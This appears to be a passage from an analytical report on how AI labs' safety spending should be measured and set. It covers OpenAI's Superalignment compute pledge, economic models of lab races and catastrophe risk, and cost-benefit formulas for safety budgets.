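Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. In posts on X, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" until they "reached a breaking point" (CNN, 2024). He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into its four-year project, and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company.

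Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and replied that the company had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical approaches to future ones. They may have sincerely changed their minds about which safety research is most useful. But such testing doesn't fulfill the pledge, because the 2023 announcement described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make current models safer.

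OpenAI has a better defense in the wording of its commitment. The company dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute. Compute that other teams used for the same problem could therefore count, while Kahn's sources described what the Superalignment team received. OpenAI could have made this argument with figures, but it didn't respond to his requests for comment.

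According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* gave a more specific estimate in 2026, reporting that the team had received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. If OpenAI's compute was tripling every year, it would have been about 2.5 times its original level when the team ended, ten months after the announcement. A fifth of the July 2023 level would by then have been 8% of the total, several times what the team reportedly got. Only the weakest reading, 5% a year, gives a figure near the reported range, at 2%. If the chips were old, measuring the team's share in chip-hours would also overstate the computing power it received.

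The pledge came up again in spring 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at the company "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. His testimony is evidence of how he ranked the work, but not of how many chips the team received. As one of the team's leaders, he also had an interest in ranking its work highly. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk's case was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company, so the dismissal doesn't show that OpenAI kept its 20% pledge.

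## Share against amount when capabilities spending drives the risk

Read literally, OpenAI's pledge promised an amount rather than a share. Whether that made the pledge less valuable depends on what safety spending achieves and on what makes AI dangerous.

On one view, the amount of safety work is what counts, because safety research produces knowledge. If a lab finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, the method is equally useful whether it took 1% of the lab's budget or half of it. On the other view, the share counts, because a lab's capabilities spending creates the danger that its safety work has to remove. Spending $500 million on safety is then a lot for a lab that spends $1 billion on capabilities, but very little for one that spends $100 billion.

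### Two labs, ranked both ways

Suppose lab A spends $30 million of its $100 million budget on safety, while lab B spends $500 million of $10 billion. A's safety share is 30% and B's is 5%, but B spends almost 17 times as much on safety. For simplicity, assume that neither lab has customers to serve and that each spends the rest of its budget on capabilities, which comes to $70 million at A and $9.5 billion at B.

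A crude formula is enough to compare the risks the two labs create:

risk = (capabilities spending)^a ÷ safety spending

The exponent *a* describes how quickly danger grows with capabilities spending. If *a* is 1, doubling that spending doubles the danger. If *a* is 0.5, it takes four times the spending to double the danger, and if *a* is 0, the spending doesn't affect the danger.

| Value of *a* | B's risk as a multiple of A's |
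|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.57 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.1 |

B is the safer lab when *a* is below about 0.57, and A is safer when it is above. Nobody has measured *a*, so two people who agree on every figure in both labs' accounts could still rank the labs differently because they disagree about *a*.

Risk may not rise smoothly with capabilities spending. A model too weak to help anyone build a weapon doesn't pose that danger, however little its developer spends on safety. With $70 million for capabilities, A probably couldn't train a frontier model in 2026, so its own risk might be close to zero. That would make A less dangerous, but it wouldn't make A's safety research more useful to anyone else. The formula also assumes that each doubling of the safety budget halves the risk. Later dollars may well achieve less than earlier ones, so the formula may overstate the benefit of large safety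 budgets.

### Published findings and private ones

The comparison changes if the labs share what they learn. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Safety knowledge always meets the first condition, since B keeps its method for catching lies even if a rival copies it, but it meets the second only if B publishes.

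In the table above, each lab benefits only from its own safety research. If both publish everything and can use all of it, each benefits from $530 million of research. This helps A far more than B. With *a* at 1, A's risk on this scale falls from 2.3 to 0.13, while B's falls from 19 to 17.9. Publishing also gives B a reason to spend too little, because B pays the whole cost of findings that protect other companies' models as well as its own.

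Once labs share their findings, a better question than which lab is safer is whether the industry is safer with a given lab in it. Suppose the other labs together spend $20 billion on capabilities, everyone publishes, and the industry's risk is its total capabilities spending divided by its total safety spending:

| Other labs' safety spending | Risk without A or B | Risk with A added | Risk with B added |
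|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | 33.3 | 31.9 | 26.8 |
| $2 billion | 10.0 | 9.9 | 11.8 |

For each dollar of capabilities spending, A spends 43 cents on safety and B about 5 cents. The other labs spend 3 cents in the first row's industry and 10 cents in the second's. Adding a lab lowers an industry's risk only if the lab spends more on safety per dollar of capabilities than the others do. B therefore lowers risk in the first industry and raises it in the second. A lowers risk in both, but it is so small that it makes little difference. On these assumptions, whether a lab lowers risk depends on its ratio of safety to capabilities spending, and the size of the effect depends on the size of the lab.

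This way of combining the two views seems better than choosing between them, but it is hard to apply. Anthropic's 6% of research compute is about 6 cents of safety research for each dollar of other research. No rival has published a comparable figure, so we don't know whether that is above the industry average. The example also assumes that the other labs carry on as before when a new one arrives, which is unlikely in a race.

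If labs keep their findings secret, the case for judging them by amount is much weaker. B's $500 million then protects only B's models, and five labs may each pay to discover the same thing, so adding up their budgets would exaggerate what the industry has learned. Labs can have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping attackers from studying a safeguard, but competition also encourages it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an all-out race would take time and resources away from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China, the likely rivals, to cooperate on it. If so, a race would reduce both the amount of safety work and the number of people each piece of it reaches.

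Much safety spending produces little that others could use, even if the lab published the results. Testing a new model for dangerous behavior mainly teaches the lab about that model, and it has to test the next one as well. This part of the budget needs to grow with the number and power of the models, so it makes sense to judge it relative to capabilities work. Others can use published safety research, so a large amount of it is valuable even from a lab that spends a low share of its resources on safety. A single figure for safety spending, whether in dollars or as a percentage, combines both kinds of work.

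### What Anthropic's growth does to the numbers

Frontier labs have grown so fast that the share of resources a lab spends on safety can easily fall while the amount rises. Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 92 times as much.

Anthropic hasn't said what share went to safety in 2023, so suppose, using invented percentages, that it fell from 30% that year to 3% by the third quarter of 2026. Safety compute would still have risen about ninefold, from $130 million to $1.2 billion a year, while spending on everything else would have risen 128-fold, from $303 million to $38.8 billion. If the company announced the ninefold increase, a critic could accurately reply that it had cut safety's share by nine-tenths.

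In the formula used for labs A and B, if danger grew with the square root of other spending, risk would rise by about 22% despite the ninefold increase. If danger grew in direct proportion, risk would be nearly 14 times as high. Risk would fall only if *a* were below about 0.46. These results count customers' compute as capabilities work, so they exaggerate the danger if much of the growth went to serving customers.

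A lab spends more on safety whenever its total spending grows faster than safety's share shrinks. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If safety's share started at 20%, Anthropic could let it fall to 5% in a year, and OpenAI to 6.7%, without either company spending less on safety. A growing safety budget is therefore weak evidence that such a company prioritizes safety, because the budget could grow even while managers gave safety less and less priority. A falling share is better evidence of how they rank safety, but it doesn't mean that anyone has taken chips away from a safety team.

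Spending is also an imperfect measure of how much compute a lab has gained. Anthropic's third-quarter bill was $9.9 billion, including $5 billion for short-term compute, which cost considerably more than similar compute under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). If the premium was 50%, which is a guess, the same compute would have cost about $8.2 billion at long-term prices. The invented safety budget would then have grown just under eightfold rather than ninefold. Improvements in chips since 2023 have the opposite effect, since a dollar now buys more computation. The $40 billion annual rate is the quarter's spending multiplied by four, and Anthropic has never spent that much in a year.

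### Why more rivals can mean less safety

So far this report has treated labs' budgets as fixed, but a lab considers its competitors when choosing its budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models that choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first. Safety reduces the chance that AGI brings "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm, but it delays AGI's arrival.

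If the same pool of resources is divided among more firms, the firms together put more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita explain in a seminar summary that a firm's haste makes catastrophe more likely only if that firm wins. In a race between two equal firms, each firm's carelessness has a 50% chance of mattering. With ten firms the chance is 10%, so each has less reason to be careful. Having more rivals also gives each firm less reason to race, because it has fewer resources and less influence over who wins. The weaker reason for care offsets only part of this, so each firm races less, but their combined speed still rises.

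Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but lowers the chance of doom only when the number of firms is below a critical threshold. Each firm then expects to gain from the arrival of AGI. Above the threshold, each expects to lose, and extra resources raise the chance of doom.

A simplified race shows how this can happen. The numbers and equations are invented for illustration and are not the paper's own. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while doom costs every firm 100. The chance of doom is half the share of resources that the winner put into speed, so a winner that split its resources evenly has a 25% chance of causing doom. Each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the firms care less about later gains and losses than about earlier ones.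 Each chooses the split that is best for itself, given what the others do:

| Number of firms | Average value to each firm of AGI's arrival, at a 25% chance of doom | Chance of doom when resources are very scarce | Chance of doom when resources are very plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +12.5 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | −12.5 | 25% | 29% |

The middle column is the expected prize of 75 divided by the number of firms, minus the expected loss of 25. With two firms, the average firm expects to gain from AGI. When both have plenty of resources, AGI will arrive soon whoever wins, so neither gains much by hurrying, and both move resources into safety. With six firms, the average firm expects to lose from AGI, and more resources bring it closer. Each firm's best hope is to win, since the winner can expect to gain 50 and each loser can expect to lose 25, so all six put more into speed.

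Firms can have reason to race even when they expect to lose from it. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same behavior with different mathematics, describing a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since both models assume a large prize for the winner and a disaster that everyone shares.

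In the six-firm example, safety's share falls from 50% to 41% as the firms get richer, and doom becomes more likely even though each firm spends vastly more on safety. This is because the example makes the danger depend on the share. If a bigger budget also bought better safety methods, growth might make the six-firm race safer. The example therefore shows only that firms under enough competitive pressure may let the share fall as they grow, not that share matters more than amount.

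In practice, the paper implies that limiting firms' compute could backfire. UChicago Harris reports Dziuda's view that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so they have room for both safety and new capabilities. But that advice is good only below the critical market size, and nobody knows whether the number of frontier labs today is above or below it. That depends on how much the labs think AGI is worth, how bad they think doom would be for them, and how much safety their money can buy. The theory takes these as given rather than estimating them from the labs' behavior.

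A legal minimum for safety's share wouldn't remove the pressure to race either. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% would cut an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe only to 53.6%, partly because labs would divert compute from serving customers and race faster.

### When safety advances at its own pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms without safety budgets. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate that the firms can't affect, and both benefit from it equally. The firms choose only how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level that current safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster that would end both firms'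 profits becomes possible, and it may become more likely as the gap widens.

The firms' behavior depends on three numbers besides the risk itself. The speed of safety progress, *g*, is a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant *h* whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If the two firms start level with each other and with safety, then:

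- they can't sustain a safe pace if *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β);
- racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium if *h* is above (1 − *g*)α;
- between these values, either pattern can last.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own. The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the risk is smaller than this, both firms do better by racing. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its own growth but still faces the risk from its rival's. Between the limits, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows for a while against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 on their scale, about 1.5% less than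 the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, and this difference is enough to keep the race going.

Suppose α = 2 and β = 1, as in that example, and *h* = 0.3. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If it advances at nine-tenths of their top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress protects against more capable models, and it also makes restraint easier because the safe pace is faster. This is a strong argument for caring about the total amount of shared safety research, including work outside the labs. The argument is weaker if risk grows in proportion to the gap, because Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost the firms' top speed.

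In this model, risk depends on how far a firm's capabilities exceed existing safety knowledge, and neither the share nor the amount it spends on safety measures that distance. A firm could spend generously on safety and still be dangerous if it went too far ahead, or spend nothing and create no risk as long as it never went beyond what existing knowledge could handle. But the model can't be used to work out how much anyone should spend on safety, because it doesn't explain where the knowledge comes from or what it costs. If much of that knowledge comes from research the labs publish, then *g* depends partly on their safety budgets, and a firm that paces could become dangerous again by cutting its own.

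Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know exactly how much capability is safe, which no real lab knows. On the other hand, the firms in their model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that if a firm's new models stay hidden until release, it can speed up in secret and build a lead before its competitor reacts. With a six-month delay and safety advancing at half of top speed, the lead would equal three months of full-speed work. When the risk is in the middle range, a long enough delay makes a safe pace impossible to sustain. They suggest that labs could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, track their internal models. Publishing a safety share wouldn't reveal a secret lead,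 because a lab could keep the share constant while it pulled ahead.

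## Diminishing returns and the best level of safety spending

How much a lab should spend on safety depends on what additional spending would achieve. Its current safety share and safety amount don't show this. The marginal return on safety spending is the reduction in risk from one more dollar, and the average return is the total reduction so far divided by total spending. If a lab funds its most useful safety work first, the average return can stay high long after the marginal return has become small. A safety team's excellent record is therefore not enough reason to double its budget.

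Economists' usual rule is to keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, which is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by its probability. Applying the rule requires putting a dollar value on a catastrophe, including the lives lost, which many people will dislike. But any limit on a safety budget implies such a value, even if no one has calculated it.

### A worked example

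Suppose a lab's risk of causing a catastrophe is

risk = p × k ÷ (k + S)

where S is its safety spending, p is the risk if it spends nothing, and k is the spending that halves the risk. The formula and the numbers are invented. With p at 10% and k at $100 million, the first $100 million brings the risk down to 5%. The next halving takes another $200 million, and the one after that takes $400 million.

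If a catastrophe would cost the company $1 trillion, its expected loss starts at $100 billion:

| Safety spending | Risk | Average loss prevented per dollar so far | Loss prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 5% | $500 | $250 |
| $1 billion | 0.91% | $91 | $8.30 |
| $3.1 billion | 0.32% | $32 | $1 |
| $5 billion | 0.20% | $20 | $0.38 |

If the company spent $5 billion on safety, it could truthfully report that each dollar had prevented an average of $20 of expected loss, even though the next dollar would prevent only 38 cents.

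To find the best level, call the cost of a catastrophe L. The company wants the lowest total of safety spending and remaining expected loss, which is S + p × k × L ÷ (k + S). One more dollar of safety spending adds a dollar to the first part and takes p × k × L ÷ (k + S)² dollars off the second. These two amounts are equal when

S = √(p × k × L) − k

For the company, this comes to about $3.1 billion. If k is larger than the original expected loss, p × L, the formula gives a negative number and the best spending is zero, because research would cost more than it saved.

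A catastrophe can cost the public far more than a company can lose, since a company can't lose much more than everything it owns. If the same catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, the best level of safety spending for society is about $31.5 billion, roughly ten times the company's preferred $3.1 billion. At the company's level, society still faces an expected loss of $316 billion, and the next dollar of spending would reduce that loss by $100. The company has no financial reason to spend that dollar, because it has already done all the safety work that pays for itself. Competition between labs can widen the gap between what companies spend and what would be best for society. A government could narrow it by making labs liable for more of the damage or by requiring them to spend more.

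If outsiders knew p and k, they could also use the formula to work out how large a loss a lab was acting to prevent. A lab spending $10 billion would be acting as though a catastrophe would cost about $10 trillion. This implied loss would be a better measure of priority than the safety share, but nobody outside a lab knows p or k, and the lab may not know them either. A small safety budget could mean that a lab's managers care little about catastrophe, think one unlikely, or doubt that more research would help.

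### When a constant share makes sense

The formula does not include the lab's total budget. Safety spending of $3.1 billion would be 31% of a $10 billion budget but only 3.1% of a $100 billion one, and it would be the right amount in both cases if the danger were the same. The danger will usually differ, because a lab that spends more on capabilities probably builds more dangerous models. The best share then depends on what else changes as the lab grows.

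Suppose the numbers above describe a lab that spends $10 billion on capabilities, and it then raises this to $40 billion. In the table, each quantity that grows does so fourfold, and the total is capabilities and safety spending together:

| Capabilities spending | What grows | Company's best safety spending | Safety's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | (starting point) | $3.1 billion | 23% |
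| $40 billion | Nothing else | $3.1 billion | 7% |
| $40 billion | p | $6.2 billion | 13% |
| $40 billion | p and k | $12.2 billion | 23% |
| $40 billion | p, k and L | $24.9 billion | 38% |

When only the starting risk grows, the best amount of safety spending doubles, but the best share falls. The share stays the same if k also grows, so that halving the risk of a stronger model costs proportionally more. That is plausible for testing, but less plausible for methods that carry over to the next model. If stronger models could also do more damage, the best share rises.

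In this example, a fixed percentage is therefore right only if p × k × L grows roughly with the square of capabilities spending. People who ask for a constant share may believe something like this, but they seldom say so, and nobody has measured how fast any of the three quantities grows.

### The 37% limit

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb used the same reasoning to calculate how much a company should spend on protecting its data. They proved that, for two broad classes of formulas linking spending to risk, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect without the extra spending.

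The limit is a fraction of the expected loss, not of the budget, so its similarity to the third of research budgets that the scientists want spent on safety is a coincidence. It is also a maximum rather than a recommended amount. In the example above, the limit is $37 billion, twelve times what is best for the company to spend.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains that the limit depends on diminishing returns. Mathematicians later extended the limit to any case in which each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Other researchers found cases outside this condition in which the limit fails. A fence, for example, may be useless until the last gap is closed. If a company expects to lose $100 billion, and a defense removes the whole risk but does nothing until $80 billion has been spent, the company should spend the $80 billion.

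The original model also counted only the company's own losses. A later version added the harm a breach does to other firms and to individuals, which makes both the best amount of spending and its ceiling higher for society than for the company.

The most vulnerable system doesn't always need the most spending. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an invented company with several databases, each of which would cost $100 million to lose. A database with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection, while one with an 80% chance gets only $3 million, because the example assumes that early spending reduces risk faster where the weaknesses are greatest. This matters for how outsiders judge labs, since a lab with a dangerous model that is easy to fix might need to spend less than a lab with a safer model whose remaining problems are hard.

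### What a whole society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies cost-benefit reasoning to a whole economy. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

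In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After a period of ten years, AI either kills everyone or never threatens them again. The baseline assumptions are:

- the risk is 1% if people spend nothing on reducing it;
- spending can remove at most half of this risk;
- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

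On these assumptions, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
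| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Safety spending is lower than in the baseline when research is less effective, but also when it is more effective, because poor research isn't worth much money and very good research achieves what is needed with little money.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a starting risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, and most of the runs with zero spending combined a low risk with ineffective research. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. For the United States, whose GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, 1% would be around $290 billion. That is about seven times what Anthropic was spending on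 compute in the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion.

The arithmetic seems to contain a mistake, however. By Jones's calculation, removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year for ten years. Yet in the baseline, people pay 15.8% a year for ten years to remove two-thirds of it. The equations appear to use ten years of safety spending to work out how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption to work out the cost. If all ten years of cost are included, the first dollar prevents only about 42 cents of expected loss, and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero.

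The formula for risk in this model meets the conditions for the 37% limit, so the best level of spending is at most 37% of 60% of a year's GDP, or about 2.2% a year for ten years. It would come close to that if research were much more effective, so that spending a year's GDP removed 99% of the removable risk. Spending between 2% and 3% a year would also be worthwhile if the starting risk were 3% instead of 1%, or if the model gave some weight to future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year may therefore still be right, but that doesn't follow from the baseline, and the simulations probably overstate how often it holds.

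The result also depends heavily on how effective research is. In the baseline, halving the removable risk takes a year's GDP, or $29 trillion in the United States, while in the worked example $100 million halves the whole risk. Both figures are guesses. Jones varies his over a wide range but has no data to narrow it.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk of extinction would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth. They imagine a benevolent planner who can keep today's economy, growing at 1.75% a year, or let AI take over. If AI takes over, the economy grows at 30% a year if the AI shares human goals, and everyone dies at once if it doesn't.

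The maximum risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a discount rate of 3% a year and a moderately fast decline, it is 0.28%. (The paper's text gives this as 0.0028%, but its table lists the probability as 0.0028.) It is 45% with a slower decline and about one in 87,000 with a faster one. Growiec and Prettner prefer the more cautious settings, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave. They add that the decision may actually be made by a few political leaders and chief executives who are much more willing to gamble than the average person. If so, a lab could spend too little on safety even if its managers expected to suffer fully from a catastrophe.

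They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety research. Their figures are good evidence that avoiding even a small risk of extinction could be worth a great deal. But a low tolerance for risk doesn't show how much risk research can remove. If research removed very little, the planner might do better to delay the AI than to pay for more research.

### Which compute to move, and when

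A lab that decides to do more safety work also has to choose what to give up for it. Gan examines this choice for a lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The lab is in an 18-month "takeoff", during which its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people lose control of AI if the lab keeps this split, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's example. A regulator can move compute into safety, but only if customers lose no more than 11.5% of the service they would have had during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

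Taking compute from capabilities research reduces the risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, because slower progress leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability. But it also delays the finished AI, and with it the point when capabilities research no longer needs its half of the chips. If customers could use all of those chips immediately, they would lose a lot from the delay, and it would be better to take the safety compute from them instead. If they couldn't use more than their original 45%, some of the safety compute should come from capabilities research too. The two sources are equally good when customers could use 63.5% of the compute after the takeoff.

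This threshold depends on the assumptions. Gan finds that if capabilities research already takes more than 64% of a lab's compute, the compute for extra safety work should come from that research, however much customers can use. By his reading of Anthropic's securities filing, paying customers made up at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so he thinks Anthropic should fund more safety work by slowing capabilities research. But the rest includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%.

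A lab's safety depends partly on where the compute for safety comes from, which the safety share doesn't show. If the shares have to stay constant and the compute comes out of the customers' share, the best allocation gives safety 14.8% of compute, leaves capabilities research at 50%, and lowers the risk to 57.7%. If customers can't use more than 45% of the compute, the best allocation gives safety 14.3%, cuts capabilities research to 40.7%, and lowers the risk to 54.8%. The second lab is safer despite its slightly smaller safety share because it develops capabilities more slowly.

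Timing matters even more. When the regulator can change the shares as the takeoff proceeds, the best plan Gan finds with customers paying starts with more than a third of all compute in safety. The share then falls in steps, reaching 5% when the AI is halfway to its final capability. This plan lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, while a constant share with the same cost to customers lowers it to 57.7%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the same kind of plan lowers it to about 14%.

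Knowledge gained early protects for longer, and customers lose less when chips go to safety early, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then. Even a crude version of the plan gives most of the benefit. If safety gets 25.8% of compute for the first 30% of capability progress and 5% afterward, the risk falls to 52.1%. Someone who watched only the safety share would see it drop by four-fifths and might accuse the lab of abandoning safety, even though the lab was following a nearly ideal plan.

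The case for spending early is weaker than it looks from these numbers. In the baseline, better AI eventually makes capabilities research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up safety research at all. Gan calculates that waiting could be better if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the takeoff. The AI Futures Project expects better models to help with safety research, which is one reason it would rather slow development later. The disagreement is about how useful AI will be to safety researchers, and changing the budget rules won't settle it.

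The main model assumes that safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount, and this is its most important assumption for the dispute about shares and amounts. Under it, a lab that keeps safety at 5% of compute learns no faster as it adds chips. That could be roughly right if experiments on bigger models need proportionally more compute, but it is less convincing for methods that carry over from smaller models to bigger ones. Gan also works through a version in which extra chips do speed up learning, which removes one of the reasons for spending early. Because the main model assumes that learning depends on the share, its results can't be evidence that the share is a better measure than the amount.

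Gan also doesn't say how much the regulator should sacrifice in total, because he doesn't put a value on avoiding a catastrophe. But he does show that when the sacrifice comes out of customers' service and the regulator can vary the shares, giving up 11.5% of that service lowers the risk by 24 percentage points. Raising the sacrifice to 34.5% lowers the risk by another 15 points, and doubling that, to 69.1%, lowers it by only six more. These diminishing returns come partly from Gan's assumptions. Half of the lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

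### Do returns to safety research diminish?

All the spending models in this section assume some form of diminishing returns, but none includes a measurement of them in AI safety research. The usual argument is that people do the most valuable work first. A lab with money for one project will choose the one it expects to achieve most, and its tenth choice will probably be worse. This is a good argument for a fixed list of projects, but research also adds to the list, and a new method for reading a model's internal workings could make a hundred later experiments more useful.

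The returns also depend on how the dangers combine. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in five independent ways, and safety researchers can eliminate these dangers one at a time, at the same cost each:

| Dangers remaining | Total risk if each has a 2% chance | Total risk if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 75% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 50% |
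| 0 | 0% | 0% |

When each danger is unlikely, eliminating each one lowers the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, so the returns are nearly constant. When each danger is likely, eliminating the first lowers the risk by only three points, because another would probably cause a catastrophe anyway, while eliminating the last lowers it by 50. People who think catastrophe is very likely therefore have a reason to expect increasing returns that people who think it unlikely don't have. The effect could still be too weak to matter if the last danger cost far more to eliminate than the first.

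Growiec and Prettner's view of AI fits the pessimistic column. They argue that there are many ways to give an advanced AI the wrong goals and only one way to get them right, and that people must succeed on the first critical try because they couldn't correct an AI that had already taken over. If that is true, solving most of the problem may prevent very little harm, and solving the last part may prevent nearly all of it. If people can instead notice and repair failures as they go, partial progress is worth much more.

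The rule about the last dollar can mislead when returns are increasing. Suppose a safety method costs $20 billion to develop and cuts the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 1%, but spending less achieves nothing. For a company that would lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, the method prevents $90 billion of expected loss, so it is clearly worth the $20 billion. But a company that had spent $10 billion would see no benefit from its last dollar and might stop, when it should either finish the project or never have started it. To avoid this mistake, the company has to compare the cost of the whole project with its benefit.

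Pooling also becomes more important. Five labs that each spent $4 billion in secret would achieve nothing, while a shared $20 billion project could protect all of them. The total spent on one project would then matter more than any lab's safety share.

It would be hard to collect evidence on which kind of returns safety research has. Gan notes that testing his predictions would require measuring how much particular safety work lowers the assessed risk, rather than counting papers or evaluations. He also finds that labs don't yet keep the accounts an auditor would need. Anthropic, for instance, doesn't plan its compute by individual workload. A lab could start by estimating a model's risk before and after each large safety project and recording the project's cost. The estimates would be rough, and the lab might still tackle the easiest problems first, but after a few years the records could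 show whether later projects were achieving less for the money.

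## Talent and ideas as the limiting input

If a lab's later safety projects achieve less than its earlier ones, even good records of what each project cost and achieved won't show why. The lab might be running out of good ideas or of people able to carry them out, or it might not have enough chips for the experiments. More money helps only if the lab can use it to get whichever of these it lacks.

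The limiting input is the one whose shortage holds output back, so adding more of the others does little. Suppose a lab has 50 safety researchers, and each can use at most 100 units of compute a year because one person can't design and interpret more experiments than that. Together they can use 5,000 units. If the lab doubles their allocation from 5,000 to 10,000, half of it sits idle. If the lab has 100,000 units of research compute in all, safety's share has risen from 5% to 10% for no benefit. Hiring ten more researchers at that point would raise output by a fifth. But if the original 50 had only 3,000 units, compute would be the limiting input, and there would be none to spare for new researchers' experiments.

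### When one input can replace another

Real research is seldom this rigid. A team that is short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run, and a team that is short of people can run experiments that a more careful team would have skipped. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

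Doubling compute alone raises progress by 37%, and doubling labor alone raises it by 46%. A lab that lost half its researchers could make up for the loss with 2.3 times as much compute. In this formula, extra compute always helps, but less and less if the lab doesn't also hire.

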